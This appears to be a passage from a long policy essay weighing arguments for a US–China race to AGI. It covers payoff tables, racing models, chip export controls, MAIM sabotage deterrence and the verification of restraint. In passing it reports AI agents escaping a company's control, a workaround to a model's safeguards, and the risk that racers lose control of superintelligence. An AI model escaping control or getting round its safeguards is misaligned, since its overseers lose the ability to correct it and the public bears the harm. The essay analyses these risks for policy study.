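Others openly compare the two dangers, arguing that an authoritarian state with AGI would be at least as bad as the disasters safety advocates fear. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Since he also dismisses the fear of AI killing everyone as a category error, he has little to weigh against that risk.

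In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build it. Amodei shares this fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that if projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party had a lead in AI, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

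A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a catastrophe too, so this version of the argument involves a trade-off between two catastrophic risks, and the result depends on how bad each would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing carries a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of AI and a 10 per cent chance that China dominates the world, while slowing down changes these to 5 and 30 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is better, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster against 35 per cent. If Chinese domination would be only a tenth as bad as losing control, slowing down is better. Racing becomes the better choice once domination is more than a quarter as bad as losing control.

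People who cite rivalry with China to set the risk aside rarely say how they weigh Chinese dominance against extinction. Extinction is permanent, while people living under a dictatorship might one day overthrow it. Proponents can answer that AI surveillance and AI armies might make revolt impossible. That is a serious possibility, but it is equally a reason to worry about any small group that controls AGI, including an American one.

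Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim also depends on the assumption that the world would be much better off if the United States won. Many Americans would find that assumption obvious, but people in a third country might not want either power to be able to dominate them.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

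A speaker can also admit that the danger is grave and still think restraint is futile. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Mowshowitz found the same idea in Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says Amodei ruled out most ways of slowing down because others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks such an adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely.

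People who make this version of the argument claim that one country can't lower the risk by holding back. They don't deny the risk or claim that anything outweighs it. But even if China is certain to build AGI, an American AGI could still add danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each country's system would have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent if both countries build one, and 10 per cent if only one country does. The second system would add no danger only if the first stopped it from ever running, or if the two would fail in exactly the same circumstances.

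The argument can also be made about rivals other than China. Anthropic used a similar one about its competitors, most of them American, when it dropped its promise to pause alone. The argument is strongest for a single company, though a government could replace that company's promise with rules for every company. It is weaker for the United States, because US decisions might affect what China does.

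### Spending the lead on safety

Racing is supposed to make AI safer in only one version of the argument. In that version, if American developers are far enough ahead, they can stop to work on alignment without losing first place.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to pull so far ahead in AI that China knows it can't win, and then to offer a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He hopes the offer would also deter a losing China from a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects.

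Amodei's plan is more gradual. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's limit, which is that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian rivals. With a lead of seven months, American companies could spend up to seven extra months on testing and safeguards. If China used smuggled chips to cut the lead to three months, the companies could spend only three. Amodei wants democracies to build the biggest lead they can so that they have "breathing room" to slow down.

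He also expects Chinese projects to be less careful, writing that they would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet his essay was prompted partly by an American company's loss of control over hundreds of its agents. The attack on Hugging Face shows that an American lead doesn't guarantee careful development, though Chinese developers may still be worse.

A lead over China improves safety only if the United States is willing to give some of it up by slowing down, and Qian doubts that it ever will. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one gave her a clear answer. She concludes from the policies they supported that their answer is "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. One way to extend the lead is to speed up American progress through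 recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

Aschenbrenner's version has a similar difficulty, because he thinks that during an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If so, each month spent on safety uses up part of a lead that could be decisive, and the leader will be most reluctant to give it up when the danger is greatest. Advocates could meet this objection by stating in advance how large a lead they would need before slowing down, and how much of it they would give up.

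### A contest with no finish line

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy could agree with it. He told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition" for the sake of national security and economic prosperity. His main principle in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) is that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.

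Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count this as racing to AGI. They argue that a race has a finish line and that there is no such thing as a "GDP race". A country that falls behind economically can catch up, but it may never get the chance if a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage.

That makes economic rivalry a poor reason to accept a catastrophic risk. It can justify subsidies, trade deals and better power grids, but the deaths of 100 million people, unlike lost market share, are irreversible. Huang doesn't claim that rivalry justifies such a risk. According to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*, he wants both open and closed models to undergo appropriate evaluation and have security safeguards. Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* shows that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, insisted at the same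 hearing that the race was about more than market share.

Speakers easily shift from talking about economic rivalry to talking about military domination because "leading in AI" can mean many things. Bauschard points out that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more of its factories, hospitals and vehicles. Chinese success with factory robots is good evidence that American manufacturers have a problem, but much weaker evidence that China is about to build a superintelligence, so it can't by itself show that a safety rule for frontier models is too dangerous.

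### Sell China the chips, or withhold them?

People who agree that the United States must stay ahead disagree about how. In September 2026 Trump attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* noted that both men wanted to keep China from catching up. Amodei opposed selling China advanced AI chips, while Trump was open to selling it some.

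The case for refusing to supply China with advanced chips starts from the importance of computing power. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering the large lead in computing power they already have. Amodei has compared supplying chips to China to supplying nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

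When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching American models at a lower cost in January 2025, many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made them "even more existentially important". This is plausible because a company that does more with each chip also gains more from each extra chip.

Huang argues that a ban on selling American chips in China protects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Huawei could use the whole Chinese market to improve its products, then sell them to the rest of the world. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he told members of Congress, referring to the earlier contest over mobile networks. He also expects Chinese developers who use American chips to become dependent on them. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Huang values China's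 AI market at $50 billion.

Much of this dispute depends on how soon AGI will arrive. If someone will build it by 2028, the chips that China can buy now matter far more than Huawei's market share in 2036. If AGI is 20 years away, a stronger Huawei could leave China with more computing power by then than it would have had without the ban. A person who accepts Amodei's timeline should therefore find Huang's argument weak, even if Huang is right about Huawei.

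American policy has swung between restricting and allowing sales of advanced chips to China. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips there. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Nvidia led lobbying against it, with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump has said China should not get.

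Few H200s reached China, partly because Beijing didn't want them. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July there had been "minimal exports" so far. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites an August filing in which Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products.

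Beijing's reluctance is awkward for Huang, because Chinese companies can't become dependent on American chips if their government won't let them buy them. It also gives Huawei a partly protected home market, whatever Washington decides. But Chinese demand for the best chips persists. On 1 December, Huang conceded under questioning by members of Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the controls.

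By then Huang had lost much of his influence over the dispute. He had resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China, and returned 11 days later. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied having believed she had such links, and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it expected to divert them. But he told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

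According to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, on the day of that hearing Scott gave the last of the leaders' approvals Congress needed to attach three bills to its defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips go, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making tools, including those from allied countries. None was law yet. Even The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a sympathetic account of the hawks' success, concedes that a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive does not answer his point about Huawei.

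Export controls have a drawback for both Trump and Amodei. China supplies rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and it can cut off the supply in retaliation. In the syndicated report that NDTV carried, Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that China would like the United States to lift its "containment measures" if it wants cooperation on AI. Amodei wants the largest possible lead and, eventually, a global agreement on pacing, but the controls that protect the lead may make the agreement harder to get.

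### Why a hawk may want strict rules at home

Someone who fears China above all can still support safety rules, and the race argument itself gives several reasons to do so. Under that argument, the advantage goes to whoever *controls* AGI, so a country that builds a system and then loses control of it hasn't won anything, and alignment is part of winning.

If AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overwhelm the Chinese army, a private company that owned it might also be able to overwhelm the American government. Few China hawks would let a company keep nuclear warheads without inspections. If they believe their own claims about AGI, they should also want inspectors in the laboratories trying to build it.

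Leaks give hawks another reason to support restrictions on American AI companies. An American breakthrough adds little to the country's lead if Chinese developers can steal it or copy it through distillation. Strict security rules would slow American companies down, but they might slow Chinese ones down more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies the same reasoning to safety testing. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay much the same.

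The rules may also slow the United States only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one or two years. A hawk who believes that estimate can accept a few weeks of testing, but one who thinks "every month counts" will hesitate.

The Trump administration has already used national security powers to restrict a model more abruptly than most safety bills would. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to it. A way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the letter, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic took the model offline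 the same day.

The letter regulated who could use the model, though, which doesn't show whether the model would obey those users. Hawks and safety advocates can agree on securing data centres and testing for dangerous abilities. They are likely to disagree when a test shows that a model is unsafe and fixing it would take longer than the American lead over China would last.

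## Does the argument for racing hold up?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. That conclusion depends on the payoffs assigned to the four possible outcomes. Critics argue that advocates of racing overrate the benefits of winning and underrate the danger, and that with more realistic payoffs, racing would not always be the better choice. The best reply is that a country can't safely hold back unless it can check that its rival has done the same.

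### One table, revised three times

The two philosophers revise the scores step by step. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, since nobody has measured them.

| Version | Both hold back | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
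| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The revised score for a mutual race is lower because speed leaves less time for safety. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a better one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, and these are of little use to a developer who would lose the race by stopping. Even with the lower score, racing still comes out ahead in both comparisons, so the advice doesn't change.

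Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense that racing no longer does better in every case. If the rival holds back, a country scores 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government relying only on this table would still race.

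The final revision raises the score for mutual restraint, because cooperation could bring joint safety research and a lower risk of war. Holding back is now better if the rival holds back, by 5 to 3, but racing is still better if the rival races, by 1 to 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will hunt the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same.

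Their case therefore depends on a country being able to influence whether its rival races. They argue that no country is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too. They take no position on what a country should do if it knows its rival will race regardless.

Raising the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 has the weakest support. The higher score assumes the benefits of a working agreement, when much of the dispute is about whether rivals could reach one and keep it. Any score above 3 would produce the same advice, so even a small gain from cooperation is enough, but with no gain the tie returns.

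A footnote raises a possibility more important than any of these revisions, that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a mutual race should score below 0, and a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that was certain to race.

### How bad is catastrophe compared with losing?

An example with invented figures shows when this would be true. Suppose the United States knows that China will race. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −d. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if only China races and 20 per cent if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, they are equally likely to win.

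- **Race.** The expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2d, or 0.4 − 0.2d.
- **Hold back.** The expected value is −0.1d.

Racing is better for the US only if a catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as winning would be good. An American who thinks it would be five times as bad should want the US to hold back, even though China won't. Changing a single assumption moves this threshold a great deal.

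| Change to the example | Racing pays if d is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 |
| American racing adds 1 percentage point of risk, not 10 | 44.5 |
| Losing is worth −1, not 0 | 9 |
| The United States has a 90% chance of winning, not 50% | 7.2 |
| Winning is worth 0.1, because rivals soon catch up | 0.4 |
| American restraint has a 50% chance of persuading China to hold back, with no winner and no risk | 2.7 |

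People who favour racing usually assume something like the second or third row: that most of the danger exists as soon as China races, or that losing to China would itself be a disaster. If losing is worth −L, the limit is 4 + 5L, so someone who considers defeat as bad as extinction should race at any value of d. When the stakes are very high, it's enough to consider defeat about a fifth as bad as extinction.

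Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this way of thinking from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, technology executive Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks. The three fear that reasoning like that behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

Opponents of racing tend to have the last two rows in mind. They doubt that a lead would last, and they think America's actions affect China's. Both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree, because they start from different estimates.

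### How careful will the racers be?

The risks in the example are fixed, but real developers affect them by choosing how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ (mu). The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

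A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team's expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and the extra risk of ε in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

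With μ at 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. The formulas for the model then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
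| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know each other's capabilities. If every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader is careful when it is far ahead but reckless when a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities have no such reason to be reckless.

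Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take large risks here, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

The percentages depend too much on the model's simple set-up to serve as forecasts, but the directions of the effects are more useful. They suggest that describing a rival's victory as the end of freedom is itself dangerous if it makes developers more willing to cut corners. They also support merging projects, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

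In an earlier model, the harm a team suffers from a disaster is never greater than the value of a successful AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. Two states each choose either to pause, which the paper assumes is safe, or to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are almost level and a catastrophe wouldn't be too harmful, both race. If it would be harmful enough, both pause out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other. Between these levels of harm, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because racing might win a state nothing.

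Their model also includes a case that should worry advocates of restraint, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the country behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is close to what American hawks expect from China. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though they argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Both facts are reasons to examine the claim that governments are changing their minds, though neither affects the algebra.

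### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI progress may be more continuous than racers often imagine, with no single advance that would let its owner overpower everyone else. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a long lead, and rivals have several ways to shorten it.

A rival could catch up by stealing the leader's AI model. A common framework has five levels of cybersecurity, and only the highest would protect a model from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, most observers placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the two philosophers doubted that a few months' work could raise them to 4 or 5. A thief would still need the skill and the chips to run and improve the model. Rivals can also catch up legally, since copying an advance is usually cheaper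 than making it, or they can sabotage the leader's data centres. Better security, perhaps with AI's help, could make theft and sabotage harder.

Even a lasting lead in AI might not quickly become a military one. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and think AI progress is unlikely to lead rapidly to military dominance. Armies still need weapons manufactured in large numbers. On this view, a country with slightly worse AI and many more drone factories might be stronger.

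The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a country could protect its submarines and missiles with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the loser of the race could still destroy the winner's cities, so the winner could not simply dictate terms.

Rendall and his co-authors answer that people guessing what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on Fearon, but it also counts against being confident that the winner of the race would dominate.

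Supporters of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion would open a huge lead before anyone could steal or copy a model. That is possible, but a country gains a strategic advantage only if someone there controls the system, and people are most likely to lose control during very rapid self-improvement. The doubts about theft and factories don't rule out a decisive advantage, but they make it uncertain, and supporters of racing should discount its value to reflect that.

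### Would fewer rules produce a lead?

Even if a long lead would be decisive, cutting safety rules might not create one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) examines the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could. It argues that this is true only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down substantially, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

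His evidence that leads don't last comes mainly from Stanford's AI Index. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had much more computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

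These figures show rapid catching up but probably exaggerate it. When two models approach the top mark on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder work. The figures also stop in February 2025, before agents could do much of the work of AI research. Abiri accepts that the bargain might be rational if being ahead for a year brought decisive benefits. His data are therefore stronger evidence against racing for a permanent commercial lead than against racing for a brief, decisive one.

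He also gives examples of rules that cause little delay or even save time. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut their authorisation time by 40 per cent. The median time for American drug reviews was 26.6 months before a 1992 law gave regulators more resources and fixed timetables, and it later fell to about 9.9 months. Both examples show that good administration can make regulation faster, but they don't show how regulation compares with having no rules. A ten-month review would also be a serious delay in a race measured in months.

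One of Abiri's own examples supports the opposing view. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri cites this to show that China regulates AI too, and it does rebut the claim that only Americans face rules. But it also shows that a safety check can delay a release by half a year. The delay seems to depend on the rule, so anyone who opposes a particular test should estimate how long it would take.

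On the last condition, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe. He expects it to encourage cyberattacks and disinformation soon, to put biological weapons within reach of more people later, and eventually to leave developers with AGI they can't control. Abolishing the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, would help a country's own terrorists as well as its companies. It would do almost nothing to speed up AI research, so even a country committed to racing should keep the screening.

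### What could go wrong on the way to winning?

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The simplest is that America could lose, since at most one side can win. A country that starts a race may provoke a rival that would otherwise have moved more slowly.

The race could also start a war. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of missiles or aircraft, and existing tests of it are often misleading, so each side might overestimate its chances of winning. Hidden cyberattacks make this worse, because a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes in a dispute that already threatens to bring the United States and China into conflict.

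Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that either country would attack simply to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who dismiss it would also be less careful about losing control of it.

The third danger, loss of control, is the one that distinguishes this race from earlier ones. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, so each new developer raises the chance that someone wrongly judges a dangerous system safe.

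*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind racing to argue against it. It accepts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It concludes that China should therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival and consider attacking it before it succeeds. Chinese generals would have good reason to worry if they believed Dario Amodei, who has written of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

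The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the argument's own assumption. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. And if China has a real chance of winning, the United States can't count on the victory that was supposed to justify the race.

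Even if nobody attacks, the developers still have to control the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. But such fast growth also makes loss of control most likely, and a system that could defeat the Chinese military could presumably defeat the American one too.

Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because whoever commanded it could also use it at home. A rushed, secret project would give the public little chance to impose limits beforehand.

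This argument is strong against anyone who predicts total dominance for the winner and also thinks the race is manageable. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring only a useful military edge, since that person can want better American AI without expecting China to start a war over it. But a military edge is worth much less than total dominance and can't justify the same risk of catastrophe, so supporters of racing who answer the argument this way also weaken their reason to race.

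The risk of war may also be lower than the argument implies, because real governments are less well informed than it assumes. An American who supports racing might hope that China won't recognize how important superintelligence is until it's too late. That hope is hard to reconcile with the claim that America must race because China is already racing.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rivals might stop each other from racing through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country began a project that threatened to give it control over everyone else, its rivals would disable the project. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A country that expected this would have little reason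 to begin such a project.

The three say they are not calling for attacks. They describe a form of deterrence that may soon exist between major powers and suggest how to keep it stable. They contrast it with proposals to win a monopoly on superintelligence and with the idea that one group might use advanced AI to disable the world's chips without asking anyone.

MAIM appeals to people who distrust treaties because it doesn't depend on friendship between Washington and Beijing. It would also slow development on both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could allow more time for safety research, but they can't tell whether it would make the world safer overall.

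Sabotage might stop a data centre, but it can't stop progress in algorithms and chips. As developers learn to do more with less hardware, there may be no single large target left. Better security could also make sabotage and hacking ineffective, leaving missiles as the only threat. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe, well-targeted damage.

Mistakes could also be disastrous. Chinese intelligence might wrongly conclude that an American data centre is training a superintelligence when it is only running a large commercial service. If China bombed it, the United States would have to decide whether to retaliate against a nuclear power over an attack that China considers defensive. Deterrence also works only if the leaders on both sides understand in advance which projects the other will attack. An AI project might cross the line gradually,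 without the visible moment of use that nuclear weapons have.

MAIM could also make alignment harder. Countries would want AI systems that can outwit a rival's systems and defend their own projects from attack. Training systems to defeat powerful human opponents may encourage the kind of behaviour that safety researchers most want to prevent. The effect may be small, since governments would probably want such systems even without MAIM.

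Other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threats would work at all. If they are right, neither side would be deterred. It would be more worrying if one government believed in its own threat and the other didn't, because the first might then carry it out.

### Can anyone check that a rival has stopped?

The most serious reply to all these critics is that countries can't verify each other's restraint. Even if both governments accept that a race would be terrible, each has to worry that the other will sign an agreement and carry on in secret. A better training method is harder to detect than a missile silo, which shows up in satellite photographs, because it can fit on a memory stick.

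The more a country would lose by holding back while its rival races, the more confident it needs to be that the rival will hold back too. If the numbers in the final table of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were real measurements, a country should hold back if it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would do the same. If holding back while the rival races scored −10 instead of 0, the country would need to be about 85 per cent sure. A trust dilemma is therefore less hopeful than it sounds for someone who thinks that losing would be catastrophic.

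Frontier development may continue to need large clusters of chips, which inspectors can monitor relatively easily. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 100 megawatts and needs power lines and cooling that are hard to hide. Researchers have also proposed mechanisms inside the chips that would help confirm how developers were using them. Together, these methods could plausibly detect a very large, undeclared training run, but they are much less likely to detect a new algorithm or a stolen model running on scattered machines.

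Inspections, like any limit on chips, become harder to enforce as developers learn to build the same system with fewer chips. If, for example, the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten, which would be much easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues (2026) leave open whether anyone could verify an agreement to restrict superintelligence and whether states would accept the monitoring this required.

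Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that arms-control inspections have worked when a weapon was easy to distinguish from civilian technology and wasn't part of the wider economy, and that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. In 2026, it looks doubtful that a project would meet them. The companies closest to self-improving AI also sell their models to the public, and the same chips can answer customers' questions and run AI research on the same day. Inspectors would have to check what the chips are being used for as well as inspect the building.

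That creates a secrecy problem, because an inspector who can see what a data centre is doing might also learn how to copy it. Researchers are trying to design checks that confirm compliance and reveal almost nothing else. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers may cut corners if they find out that a rival is close behind, which suggests another reason to limit what inspections reveal. An ideal inspection would therefore show each country that the other was keeping the agreement without revealing how capable the other's AI was.

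Countries also need to deter violations, not just detect them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for doing so beyond severe economic sanctions. A government that expected to dominate the world might accept a year of sanctions. But the Cold War showed that bitter rivals can cooperate on dangerous technologies when both fear the alternative.

How quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on how long a lead has to be before it becomes decisive. If a few months would be enough, inspectors would have to detect cheating within weeks. If a country needed to be several years ahead, they could miss a good deal of cheating and still raise the alarm in time. The people who most want to race usually believe a short lead would be decisive, so they also have the strongest reason to call verification inadequate.

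But failure to verify restraint wouldn't by itself justify racing. The United States would have to expect its rival to race, as at the start of the example with the invented figures. Whether it should race too would still depend on how much danger a second racer adds and how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat.

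## Is China racing to superintelligence, and how does it treat the risk?

The United States and China compete over chips, models and the use of AI in industry and the armed forces. The argument that the United States should race depends on a stronger claim, that China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first in order to dominate its rivals. Several Chinese companies say they want to build such systems, but the public evidence that the Chinese state has made this its goal is much weaker.

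### Where the story of a race came from

In a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks from technology at the University of Cambridge, compared the rhetoric of the AI race with the reality. He concluded that the story of China racing towards superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this line.

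"When the Chips Are Down", a paper he wrote with three co-authors in April 2026, traces how the technology industry has used the story. One of the four summarised their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on advertisements, lobbying documents and congressional testimony. American fears rose sharply in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman was already warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

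People have since used the rivalry to support opposite policies. Some of Biden's officials feared that AGI was close and wanted to slow China down by withholding chips. Some of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, and David Sacks described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips widely. Companies have also used the rivalry to try to influence policy. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI invoked China in every one of its policy proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, mentioning it more than 30 times in total.

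This history is good evidence that companies found the story useful, and gives us reason to check their claims about China carefully. Rendall and his co-authors compare this history to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. But a company can profit from a true claim, so tracing who spread the story can't show that it is false.

Some people spread it for reasons other than profit. Some of the ideas behind Biden's chip controls came from researchers worried about catastrophic risk. Two of the institutions that shaped his policy, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks. The article discloses that the same foundation, now renamed, is Transformer's main funder, so its criticism extends to its publisher's own backer.

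### Is the threat from China a pretext?

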